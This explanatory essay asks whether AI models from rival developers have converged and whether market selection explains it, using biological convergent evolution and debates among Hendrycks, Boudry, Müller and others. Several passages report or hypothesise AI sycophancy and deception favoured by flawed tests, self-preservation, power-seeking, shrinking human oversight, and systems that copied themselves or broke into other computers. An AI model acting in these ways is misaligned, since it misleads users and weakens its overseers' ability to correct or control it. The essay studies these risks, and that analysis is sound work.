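# Whether AI models from different developers have become alike, and whether market selection explains it

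## What convergence means and why it might show selection

Convergence means that AI models from rival companies become more alike over time. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers, the companies that train their own leading models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot in China. By 2026, people commonly said that these models had similar abilities, talked in similar ways and made similar mistakes. Some writers take the resemblance as a sign that the market shapes AI roughly as natural selection shapes animals. Others attribute it to shared training data, copying or ordinary good engineering.

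### Four kinds of trait

A trait is any measurable property of a model, and the talk of likeness runs together four kinds.

Capabilities are what a model can do, such as summarise a long document or write working computer code. A persona is the character and manner an assistant shows across conversations, including its stock phrases. For example, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) notes that when a user asks for a metaphor about time, the usual answer is that time is a river. Agent features let a model act as well as answer. A coding agent, for instance, can change a project's files and run the program to check whether it works. Failure modes are the ways a model goes wrong. The one most users have met is false information stated confidently, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, still lists among the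 limits of current systems.

Models can converge on one of these four kinds of trait without converging on the others. Two companies' models could become equally good at coding while their personas become less alike, so a finding about one kind of trait is weak evidence about the others.

### How a model gets its traits

A developer first collects a very large number of examples, mostly from the internet, and feeds them to a neural network, a web of simple processing units with adjustable connections. Whenever the network predicts the next piece of text wrongly, the training procedure adjusts the connections slightly. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can only continue a text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows such a model treating an instruction as text to continue, so it might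 follow a request for a cake recipe with three more requests.

Post-training covers the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with example answers. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes this stage as continued next-word training on a much smaller body of curated dialogues, in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. In the next stage, preference training, people or sometimes another AI model rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind that ranks high. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, which a computer can often check for mathematics and code. Developers also wrap the finished model in software that lets it plan, browse or use tools, so an agent feature may depend as much on that software as on the model.

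A trait can enter at any of these points, and rivals have more in common at some than at others. Every large developer pre-trains on the public web, but the curated dialogues are expensive and companies guard them.

They cannot guard them completely, because of distillation, the training of one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and they can also distil a competitor's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The student may pick up more than skill, because, as *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out, a teacher that can recite parts of its own training data will pass some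 of that data on in its outputs. Distillation can therefore carry a trait from one company's model to another's even if nobody at the second company chose it.

### Alike at one date, or growing alike

High similarity is easy to mistake for convergence. Suppose researchers put the same 100 questions to two developers' models in 2024 and again in 2026, and count the questions on which the two answers differ:

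- Pair one: 10 differences in 2024, 12 in 2026. Very alike, and moving slightly apart.
- Pair two: 60 differences in 2024, 40 in 2026. Still quite unlike, and converging.

The second pair converged and the first did not, but someone who looked at them only in 2026 would probably report the opposite.

The research literature does not always distinguish similarity at a single date from growing similarity over time. Fortier and colleagues use "convergence" for the first. In one experiment, they collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and scored how similar a model's answers to the same prompt were in meaning. After the first stage of post-training, most prompts already scored above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical. This result is relevant to where similarity comes from, but it compares each model only with itself, so it does not show whether any two developers'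 models have become more alike.

Biologists have also had trouble measuring convergence in animals. In *Challenges and advances in measuring phenotypic convergence*, Grossnickle, Brightly and colleagues tested a popular family of measures and found that they often labelled lineages convergent when the lineages were diverging. They proposed calculating the distance between lineages at specific points in time. For AI, this would mean comparing the 2024 models with one another, then the 2026 models with one another, and checking whether the differences have shrunk. Comparing one company's old model with another's new one would mix up convergence with the general progress of the field.

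Even a real fall in differences may mean little if researchers measured many traits. Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, relay a warning that the more traits an analysis includes, the more likely it is to find convergence in some subset of them. If researchers compare two chatbots on fifty habits of style, a few will have drawn closer by luck. Researchers therefore need a baseline for how much similarity or change to expect if the proposed cause were absent.

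### Sharks and dolphins

The idea that likeness can reveal selection comes from biology, where the standard example is the shark and the dolphin. Sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals, but both have a sleek, tapering body and fins for gliding through water. They did not inherit this shape from a common ancestor. One clue is that a shark's tail beats from side to side, while a dolphin's beats up and down because its skeleton follows the mammal pattern, as The Panda's Thumb's *Looking through squid shaped lenses* (2013) explains. Biologists use the term convergent evolution when lineages with different starting points arrive at a similar form.

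The likeness extends beyond the outline to the skeleton. Motani and Shimada (2023), in *Skeletal convergence in thunniform sharks, ichthyosaurs, whales, and tunas*, compared the backbones of four groups that share a tuna-like build: tunas, the family of sharks that includes the great white, modern whales (including dolphins), and the extinct marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs. Their widest vertebra measured on average 9.1% of the length of the tail stem, compared with 4.9% in the other animals studied. All four groups shared this thick backbone and two other skeletal features, and all three features plausibly help with fast, steady swimming.

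The shared shape is evidence of selection because the groups reached it separately while facing the same physical problem. Water resists every body that moves through it, so a build that cuts drag and adds thrust helps any large animal that cruises after quick prey. If fish, reptiles and mammals all end up with that build, the pressure was probably strong. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* argues that a complex trait is very unlikely to arise several times without common selection. The review adds that the argument is weaker for simple traits. Each position in a protein has only 20 possible building blocks, so two proteins will sometimes match there by chance. By the same logic, if AI models share a habit of answering in bullet points, which has few alternatives, that should be much weaker evidence of selection than if they share an elaborate way of handling a long task.

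Dolphins and sperm whales both beat their tails up and down, a trait they inherited from mammal ancestors. Counting them as two separate signs that the sea favours vertical tail beats would count one event twice, and sharks swim well with a side-to-side beat. A similarity inherited from a common ancestor shows at most that the trait has not been ruinous, and is not independent evidence about selection pressure.

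Independence is a matter of degree. *Addressing convergence in the emerging era of structural phylogenetics* objects to the usual phrase "unrelated lineages" because all living things are related if one goes back far enough. Sharks and dolphins, for example, both inherited a backbone. The useful test is whether the common ancestor already had the particular trait in question. AI models have no literal ancestors, but a shared source, such as the same web text or the same published training method, can similarly give several models the same trait.

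Even when lineages are independent, convergence alone does not establish selection. *What does convergent evolution mean?* (2015) distinguishes biologists who use the term only for a pattern from those who use it for a pattern caused by a particular process. Treating evidence of the pattern as evidence of that process assumes the conclusion. A purely random process can produce a good deal of convergence, and Speed and Arbuckle note that constraints on the forms an organism can take can also produce it. Stayton (2015), in *The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution*, therefore asks researchers to state their working definition. For AI, the pattern definition is safer because the cause is in dispute.

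### What selection requires

Selection is change that results when some variants spread more than others because of their traits. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970), which remains the usual reference. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) restates them for AI under the names below.

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
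2. Retention: later members tend to resemble the earlier ones they derive from.
3. Differential fitness: different variants spread at different rates.

None of the listed conditions involves genes. Lewontin says that cultural inheritance would work as well as any other kind, so the scheme might apply to software. A developer passes traits from one model to another when it reuses last year's training data or borrows a rival's training recipe.

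Selection can also happen without a shortage of resources. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. Both grow, but if one divides faster, its share of the population rises. Similarly, selection could occur among AI developers even if all of them were gaining customers, as long as some gained customers faster because of how their models behave.

The 1970 wording required fitness itself to be heritable, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to reproductive success from then on. Only the trait has to be inherited. The resemblance can also be loose. Given the other conditions, parents and offspring need only be more similar than individuals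 picked at random from the two generations. A new model could therefore differ a great deal from its predecessor and still satisfy the retention condition.

One of Godfrey-Smith's problem cases is a population of two types in which disease kills one type faster, so the mix changes although no member has reproduced. He is inclined to treat such culling as a part of natural selection that is not enough on its own. The case applies rather well to AI. When a company withdraws an unpopular model, the range on sale changes in the same way, but the next generation will differ only if developers build on the models that survived.

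Engineers design AI models on purpose, but that does not rule out selection. Godfrey-Smith notes that the standard conditions for selection do not distinguish between natural and artificial selection, and breeders have repeatedly produced the same traits in different farmed species. But deliberate design can also make models converge without any selection among them, if every developer redesigns its own model to add the same feature and no variant ever outgrows another.

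Complete convergence would even remove the first condition, because once all models have a trait, selection has no variation in it to act on. Evidence that selection spread the trait must therefore come from the period when only some models had it.

If models from different developers have grown more alike, market selection is one of three possible explanations. Under market selection, customers, revenue and investment determine which variants spread, and the traits they favor crowd out the alternatives. This explanation fits Hendrycks's argument that competition may come to shape AI more than its makers' intentions do. The second is that engineers at each company worked out what performs well and made the same choices, without weaker variants first having to lose customers. The third is that the models draw on the same web text, the same published methods and one another's outputs. Their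 likeness would then be closer to that of siblings, which comes from shared ancestry, than to that of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes separately.

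## The view that market selection made the models alike

On the market view, competition for customers and money has made AI models alike, roughly as living in the sea gave sharks and dolphins similar bodies. Companies that sell to much the same customers should therefore end up with similar models, whatever they originally intended.

### An older idea from economics

Market selection can work even if nobody understands it. Suppose ten cafés open near a station and each owner picks opening hours on a hunch. The cafés that happen to open at six get the commuters' business, and most of the others run out of money. New owners copy the hours of the successful cafés. A few years later nearly every café opens at six, though perhaps no owner ever worked out why six was a good hour.

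Economists described this kind of process decades before today's AI models. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), which stages such a competition among AI agents, cites Armen Alchian's article *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) for the point that evolution can drive behaviour in an economy even when individuals are unaware of it. It also cites Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* for the view that market competition is itself an evolutionary process, in which incentives determine who survives and who influences the next generation.

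The café owners chose their hours on purpose, as engineers choose an AI model's design, but competition determined which choices lasted.

### How AI meets the three conditions

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, applied this reasoning to AI in 2023. He cites neither Alchian nor Nelson and Winter's book, though he lists economics among the fields that have borrowed Darwin's framework. He worries mainly that AI agents will become dangerous, and he mentions similarity between rival products only in passing.

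The argument's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, even without selfish intent. His example is a lion that kills cubs fathered by rivals and so spreads its own genes without planning to. Only the first premise bears on whether market selection made the models alike, and it rests on Lewontin's three conditions.

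On variation, Hendrycks argues that the world will contain many different AI agents rather than one all-powerful system. His reasons are that progress has been gradual enough for several groups to keep up, and that an army, a company and a private user want different things from an AI. He adds that varied groups often make better decisions than uniform ones, as when a jury is more accurate than a single expert.

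If specialised systems do better in their own niches, market selection should preserve some differences between models. A law firm and a primary school, for example, might favour quite different assistants. The theory therefore predicts convergence only where customers want roughly the same thing, and anyone who uses it to explain likeness has to show separately for each trait that they do.

For retention, he lists many ways in which one generation of AI can resemble the last. A developer can modify the code of an earlier system, as Google does with its Chrome browser. One AI can imitate another's behaviour or produce training data for its successor. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures (network layouts), datasets and training environments that worked well before. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026)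 takes a similarly broad view and counts distillation as one way a line of models replicates.

The theory therefore includes copying between companies. Hendrycks mentions the firms that imitated TikTok's short clips after TikTok succeeded with them. In the future he imagines, companies with weaker AI designs copy the stronger ones.

His longest example is the web browser. Users gave up Microsoft's Internet Explorer because pages broke in it and it had a reputation for being slow and unsafe. Microsoft retired it in 2022 in favour of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome because Chrome had won. This episode involves market selection, copying and a shared source all at once. So evidence that one AI developer took a trait from another shows how the trait spread, but market selection may still be the reason it did.

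But copying meets only the second of the three conditions, retention. If developers copied rivals' features regardless of how well they did, there would be no selection. Whether copying what succeeds should count as selection is also disputed.

The last condition is differential fitness. Hendrycks defines a system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, meaning how widely people use, copy or imitate it. A mediocre model that many people use and imitate is therefore fitter than a very accurate one that nobody adopts. He expects accuracy and efficiency to help an AI spread, but harmful traits may help it too, and the definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

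### Why good intentions may not be enough

Hendrycks thinks that competition will make a developer's decision not to build a harmful trait matter less than one would hope. He imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law, and others telling them not to get caught. The second kind of agent has all the options of the first, plus some profitable illegal ones. If the first kind loses business to the second, the population of agents will change even if the careful companies' agents become no worse.

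He expects human oversight to shrink in the same way. At first a company checks its AI's work closely. After months without a correction, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them, and a rival that keeps paying for them falls behind. Each step can look sensible to the manager who takes it. He contrasts this with a happier story, in which a single well-meaning laboratory dominates the field and its researchers' intentions shape nearly every AI, but he considers that highly improbable.

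The closest thing to historical evidence in Hendrycks's paper is the example of chess programs. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion using explicit rules that people could read and a computer that searched 200 million moves a second. In the 2010s AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. After about two hours it could beat typical human players, and it could also learn Go, but nobody could tell why it made a particular move. Hendrycks treats this as a case of competition reducing safety, because the field gave up transparency to gain performance.

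Many developers certainly made that trade at about the same time. But the example does not show that laboratories using the older method had to lose customers before the field changed. Researchers might have read the same results and switched, which would make the change a case of shared engineering judgement.

Hendrycks also argues that once the three conditions hold, natural selection is certain and only its intensity is in question. He expects selection to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if they are numerous and varied, or if economic or international competition is fierce. Coordination among companies or governments could make it less intense. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the likeness between models is due to selection. The conditions would hold even if selection accounted for only a fiftieth of it.

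### Four traits that might evolve more than once

Eyes, teeth and camouflage evolved separately in different branches of life. Hendrycks suggests four traits that might do the same in AI.

Market selection can favor models that are useful, since people tend to adopt products that help them. It can also favor models that only appear useful, because a user who believes that an AI is helping will keep using it whether or not the belief is true. Training can have the same effect, because people who reward answers they think are right will also reward answers that repeat their own mistakes. The result may be a model that tells users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

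The third trait is self-preservation, or behaviour that makes a system harder to switch off. He compares an AI that people can easily deactivate with one that a firm depends on heavily for its daily operations. The second will probably last longer, even if it has nothing like a wish to survive. The fourth is power-seeking. An agent with more influence and resources can do more for its owner, which encourages more people to adopt it, and it may also be able to pressure people into keeping it.

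Some of these four would be much stronger evidence than others. Every explanation of why the models are alike predicts that models will become more useful, so growing usefulness is not evidence for one explanation over another.

Sycophancy looks more promising, but the reason given for it mixes training with market selection. If every developer trains its models on human approval, every model could learn to flatter before any customer has compared it with a rival. A market explanation would need further evidence, such as more flattering models gaining users at the expense of blunter ones.

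Self-preservation raises a different problem. If companies find an AI model hard to remove, the cause may be how they installed it rather than a trait of the model. Firms keep old payroll software for years because replacing it is difficult, even though the software does nothing to prevent its replacement.

### What the list leaves open

Hendrycks offers the list as speculation and gives no dates, rates or measurements. Nothing researchers could observe in 2026 would contradict it outright, because a trait that has not yet appeared might appear later.

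Depending on the missing rates, selection could have made the models nearly uniform by now or left them much more varied. Lo and Zhao estimate that one cycle of training and deployment takes three months to a year, which means there have been 4 to 16 cycles in the four years since ChatGPT came out. Suppose a variant starts with 10% of the market, and its ratio to everything else grows by half in each cycle. It would have 36% of the market after 4 cycles and almost 99% after 16.

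A claim about market selection also needs a measure of fitness. Users, revenue and number of imitators are all reasonable measures of how far a model has spread, but they can give different results. A model that anyone can download free might have thousands of modified descendants but earn very little, so it would rank high by number of imitators and low by revenue.

The paper uses the phrase "fitness convergence" for a more remote possibility. Hendrycks imagines AIs that can rewrite their own values. Those whose only goal is to spread outcompete the rest, so the survivors end up with the same values. This is a forecast about self-modifying systems, not an explanation of why today's assistants sound alike.

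### Restatements from 2026

The best-known recent version of this view comes from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control which systems reproduce, as a farmer does with cattle. In their "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from the open environment and nobody controls it.

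The market for AI models has features of both scenarios. Each developer chooses which of its own models to build on, as a breeder does. But customers choose between models by standards that no developer sets, and every developer has to respond to their choices. The more the market works like breeding, the more a resemblance between models may reflect what developers chose to select for.

Digital evolution could also run much faster than biological evolution. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could inherit traits its predecessors acquired, which biological offspring generally cannot, and could improve by design instead of relying on chance mutations. A language model might identify a function it lacks, find code that provides it and add that code to itself. An article in Stuff compares this to horizontal gene transfer, the passing of genes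 between organisms that are not parent and offspring.

If useful traits can pass from one line of models to another in this way, rival models could become alike very quickly. But their likeness would then be weaker evidence of market selection because, unlike sharks and dolphins, the lines would not have developed their similarities independently.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who regards present AI as domesticated, replied that the paper overstates how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. They argued that as systems grow more complex, evaluators can judge only how they behave, and a limited set of tests may miss a rare, catastrophic failure. If so, breeders who use similar tests could produce models that look alike on those tests but differ in ways nobody has checked.

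Müller and colleagues support this reply by pointing out that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's. They also cite his paper for the argument about testing, so the two statements of the view are not entirely independent.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but hard to apply. Regulators do not yet have the reproducible test they would need to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to call for controls. Without a measure, it is also hard for someone explaining convergence to say how far selection has moved beyond the breeders' control.

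Pilgrim and colleagues count Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (2026) among the warnings that AI may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways, but its title rejects the importance that Hendrycks gives to selfishness. The market explanation of the models' likeness could hold either way, because it requires strong selection but does not require selfish traits to win.

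### Cowen's objection and the models built since

In an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the argument was entirely verbal. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models and asked why not build one here. He named two assumptions that such a model should contain.

The first was that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Users had already shown this by preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The second was that people can use contracts with AIs much as they do with employees, such as by tying reward to results. People may stop investing in an AI that shirks altogether, and then it does not spread.

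Cowen doubted that market selection would favour ruthless agents, since most people do not look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. He did not deny that selection happens, and on his view it might make the models alike by making all of them agreeable.

Several researchers have since built models of the kind he asked for. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated a population of AI models, each with a set of "beliefs". Each belief had one number for how good it looked on a test and another for how much good it actually did. Models with higher test scores were more likely to become parents of the next generation. Eicher intends inheritance to stand for reused data, transferred architectures and further training of an earlier version, and selection for usage and funding.

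The results depended mainly on how well the test tracked real value. When the test had no connection to real value, about 35% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive, meaning they looked good but did harm, up from an expected 25% at the start. With a perfect connection, no deceptive beliefs remained. This supports the idea that a market can favour AIs that only appear useful, and shows that this is avoidable if buyers can tell which AIs are actually useful.

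Less expectedly, stronger selection in the simplest version brought the population to its final state sooner but hardly changed that state. The share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% across the whole range of selection strengths that Eicher tried. Children in this version were exact copies of their parents, and chance played a large part in which lines died out. A population can therefore become uniform under quite weak selection, because so many of its members descend from a few ancestors. Someone who saw only the final population might wrongly conclude that selection had been strong.

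When Eicher let beliefs mutate between generations, strong selection had much more variation to act on, and the average test score reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. Real value fell slightly as selection grew stronger. The simulation used randomly generated numbers and identical evaluators, with no separate companies, so it shows what selection on a flawed test can do but does not estimate what it has done to commercial models.

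Lo and Zhao come closest to Cowen's first assumption. In their model a running copy of an AI can spend part of its resources on helping people, or put everything into producing more copies. Helping costs it a fraction *c* of its output. People hand out rewards worth a fraction *B* of normal output. They reward a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how well they tell the two apart. In ordinary times helping pays for itself if

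(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*.

Suppose helping reduces a copy's output by 20%, and being judged helpful brings a reward worth 50%. If people judge correctly nine times in ten, a helpful copy produces 1.25 units on average and an unhelpful one 1.05, so selection favours AIs that always help. If people judge correctly only six times in ten, the figures are 1.10 and 1.20, and the unhelpful copies spread faster. The two kinds do equally well when people judge correctly 70% of the time. If people judge no better than chance, selection never favours helping, however large the reward.

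Helping can sometimes survive even when it brings no net benefit in ordinary times. A shared failure might stop every copy of a model at once, and if people then restart the helpful copies first, past helpfulness works as a kind of insurance. But this also requires accurate judgement. In the example with 60% accuracy, Lo and Zhao's formula still gives no helping when one such failure occurs every fifty cycles.

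Cowen's conclusion therefore requires people both to want pleasant AIs and to be able to tell genuinely pleasant AIs from ones that only seem pleasant. The model also makes the market view of likeness more precise. Models with the level of helpfulness that makes a line grow fastest will eventually outnumber all others, so developers who face the same customers should end up at the same level. That level should differ between developers whose customers are better or worse judges, which is testable in principle.

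Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers future AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each design receives. Harris proves that fitness need not rise steadily under these conditions. In the simplest case, where each program designs exactly one successor, the successors can keep getting worse forever because there are no alternatives to select from.

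Fitness rises to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, roughly one whose descendants remain just like itself. This is a much stronger form of retention than Hendrycks requires. His weaker condition may be enough for natural selection to occur, but it does not guarantee that fitness will increase. Even if fitness reaches its highest level, the surviving programs need not be alike, since two very different designs could be equally fit.

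Harris also supports the list's entry on appearing useful. If an AI gains fitness from fooling human judges as well as from its real ability, selection favours both the ability and the deception. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. None of these models is built around Cowen's second assumption, that people can control AIs through contracts.

Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares how quickly a population adjusts to a changed environment under three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, each individual keeps the behaviour it inherited, and the better-suited types gradually become more common. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. If learning works well enough,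 agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest. Darwinian evolution can take arbitrarily long if the best-suited type is rare at the start.

AI development resembles the two faster kinds much more than the slow one. A team that learns how to fix a fault can build the fix into its next model, without waiting for the faulty models to lose customers. If rival models have become alike within 4 to 16 cycles, the main cause is more likely to be improvements that developers passed on directly than customers slowly abandoning the worse products. Customers may still have strongly influenced which improvements developers looked for.

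## The view that developers chose the same traits because they work

Rival models may be alike simply because engineers at each company could see what would work and built it. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the fullest case for emphasizing foresight over blind competition. They were answering Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will make AI selfish, so they do not discuss whether different companies' models resemble one another, but much of their reasoning also applies to that question.

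### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but object that these are only a minimum, which very different processes can satisfy. They sort these processes using the "Darwinian space", a scheme from one of Godfrey-Smith's later books. Each dimension measures a property that varies by degree, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents, or how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Textbook natural selection sits in one corner, with plenty of variation, accurate copying and small steps. More marginal cases include empires, which can outgrow their neighbours without having offspring, and most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but never mutate.

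AI development differs considerably from textbook natural selection. In the textbook case, offspring inherit only from a few parents, so lines of descent branch like a tree. AI developers also borrow from rivals, so the lines merge as well as branch, and Boudry and Friederich argue that this weakens selection. If every line picks up a useful trait within months, no line has time to outgrow the others because of it. Changes are also larger in AI development, since engineers can replace a whole design at once.

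Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the fact that engineers have some idea what a change will do before they make it, whereas mutations in animals happen regardless of whether they will help. Aircraft designers relied partly on trial and error, but they also knew the physics, so they could reject a bad wing before building it.

People can use foresight both when they decide which variants to make and when they decide which to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the second decision matters more, because it determines whether selfish traits are an advantage. In explaining why models become alike, the first matters at least as much, because developers who all add the same feature make their models more alike without any selection.

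### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich use domestication to show what guided selection can do. They judge whether an animal is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. People decide which dogs breed, so dogs are domesticated, whereas most house cats choose their own mates and are at best partly domesticated. For many generations, breeders have favoured meek, obedient dogs and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. This process meets Lewontin's conditions throughout, yet the result is close to the opposite of selfishness. Domestication does not guarantee safety, however. Some fighting dogs are vicious because their breeders wanted them to be, and the same would be true of a military AI.

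By this test, today's AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. GPT-5 did not emerge from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that companies hurry to change a chatbot that encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave a spouse. Some models have become so cautious that users complain they are boring. If every company punishes the same embarrassing behaviour, their assistants could well develop the same cautious manner.

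That "if" matters because breeders who want different things get different animals. People bred both poodles and rottweilers from wolves. Domestication therefore explains the likeness between models only where developers want much the same thing. It is also a form of selection, done by developers instead of the market, so the comparison doesn't settle whether most of the likeness came from selection or from engineers making the same improvement at the same time.

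Breeders may have had less foresight than the comparison suggests. Spengler, Tang and Dal Corso (2025) describe how researchers have moved away from models of rapid, deliberate domestication and towards slow, unconscious processes in many parallel lineages. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, dispute that human control defines domestication. This work weakens the case for using domestication as a model of people choosing traits in advance, but it has little effect on the argument about docility, which requires only that friendly animals leave more offspring.

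Boudry and Friederich also concede that engineers cannot fully explain how a large neural network produces its results, just as breeders once knew nothing about genes. Breeders sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as a new potato variety that turned out to be poisonous. AI development may be returning to that older kind of engineering, with more trial and error and less theory. The less engineers can predict, the more they have to build several versions and keep the one that tests best, which means selection takes place inside the company, based on test scores instead of customers' choices.

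### If AI systems escape human direction

The argument holds only while people stay in charge. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would "go feral" if they began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, and that blind selection could then take over. They expect that after many generations such systems would seek dominance and resist being switched off, much as Hendrycks fears. Even then, they think, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance.

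In 2026 Boudry disagreed with Müller and colleagues about how close this is. Both sides start from nearly the same distinction, since the "breeder" scenario in *Evolvable AI* corresponds to domestication and the "ecosystem" scenario to going feral. But Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry sets out and answers their objections.

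One objection is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what lets people control animals. Farmers selected animals for the colour of their fur or the taste of their milk, which doesn't affect whether people can control them. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the same team warns that selecting for intelligence will make AI better at deceiving people and more likely to do so. Boudry replies that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about agents that can run code and use the internet.

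Another objection is that no one is in central control. Once a developer publishes a model for download, hobbyists, companies and criminals can copy and alter it. Müller and colleagues write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that thousands of separate farmers produced medieval crop varieties, often without meaning to. He adds that a single type of AI is less likely to emerge when many people select for different things, just as dogs became many breeds. If Boudry is right, selection by many people with varied aims should make models less alike, so any remaining likeness probably reflects preferences those people share, or something that happened before they began selecting.

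Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after release. A developer may want a docile model while platforms favour whatever keeps users engaged, and markets may reward a quick launch over a safe one. Boudry accepts this but still calls it breeding, because people are choosing traits that they value, as tobacco companies did when they made cigarettes more addictive. Whichever term is used, if engaging models do better everywhere, rival models could all gradually become more engaging even though no developer planned it.

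The journal PNAS then printed a short version of Boudry's case and a reply from Müller and colleagues in July. They argue that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They do not attribute this ability to evolution, but say it could let uncontrolled evolution begin.

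Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that real deception requires a feedback loop in which the deceiver spreads because the deception works. In his view, nothing about a deployed model's future depends on whether it fools anyone. That seems too strong. If users stay with a model that flatters them, its developer has a reason to make the next one flatter them too. Boudry himself had argued earlier that companies retrain models that deceive, which would mean deceptiveness does affect what gets passed on. He does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as Müller and colleagues propose.

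Both sides agree that people have so far decided which commercial models get successors, so the similarity between models by 2026 arose under human direction. Their exchange does not settle how much of that direction was foresight.

### The same problem, the same solution

When an engineering problem has only a few good solutions, able teams tend to find the same ones. The Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320 both have swept-back wings with an engine under each, at least partly because both were designed to carry similar loads and are subject to the same aerodynamics.

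In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026), an independent researcher, looked for this pattern in the architectures of neural networks, the layouts that determine how information flows through them. Spiro catalogued fourteen architectural traits that different groups had invented three to five times. Attention, normalisation and gating were each invented five times. Attention lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter most for the part it is processing, normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and gating controls how much of a signal passes through.

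Spiro counted inventions as independent if they came from different research groups working in different areas of application. A stricter count, which also excluded inventions with shared authors, left four each for attention, normalisation and gating. Some of these areas were not very different, since three of the four normalisation inventions were in computer vision and three of the four gating inventions were in language processing. Researchers can also learn from one another through papers and conferences, which sharks and dolphins could not do. Spiro acknowledges this and treats the counts as upper limits.

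Spiro also calculates that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology. That figure is not very informative, because Spiro divides the AI counts by roughly 20 major research groups and the biological counts by millions of species.

Spiro attributes the repeated inventions to the structure of the problem rather than the mechanism of selection. If only a few kinds of design perform well, blind mutation and deliberate engineering would both lead to similar designs, though engineers would probably get there sooner.

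The evidence for this comes from 935 published experiments in which researchers removed or changed one part of a network and measured the effect. In the 568 cases where they removed a part completely, performance fell in 68%, hardly changed in 19% and improved in 13%. In the organisms Spiro uses for comparison, only 1% to 6% of mutations help, but the distribution has a similar overall shape, with a few changes doing far more harm than the rest. Spiro reasons that directed engineering should have changed the whole shape if the search method controlled the outcome, but it seems to have raised only the share of improvements.

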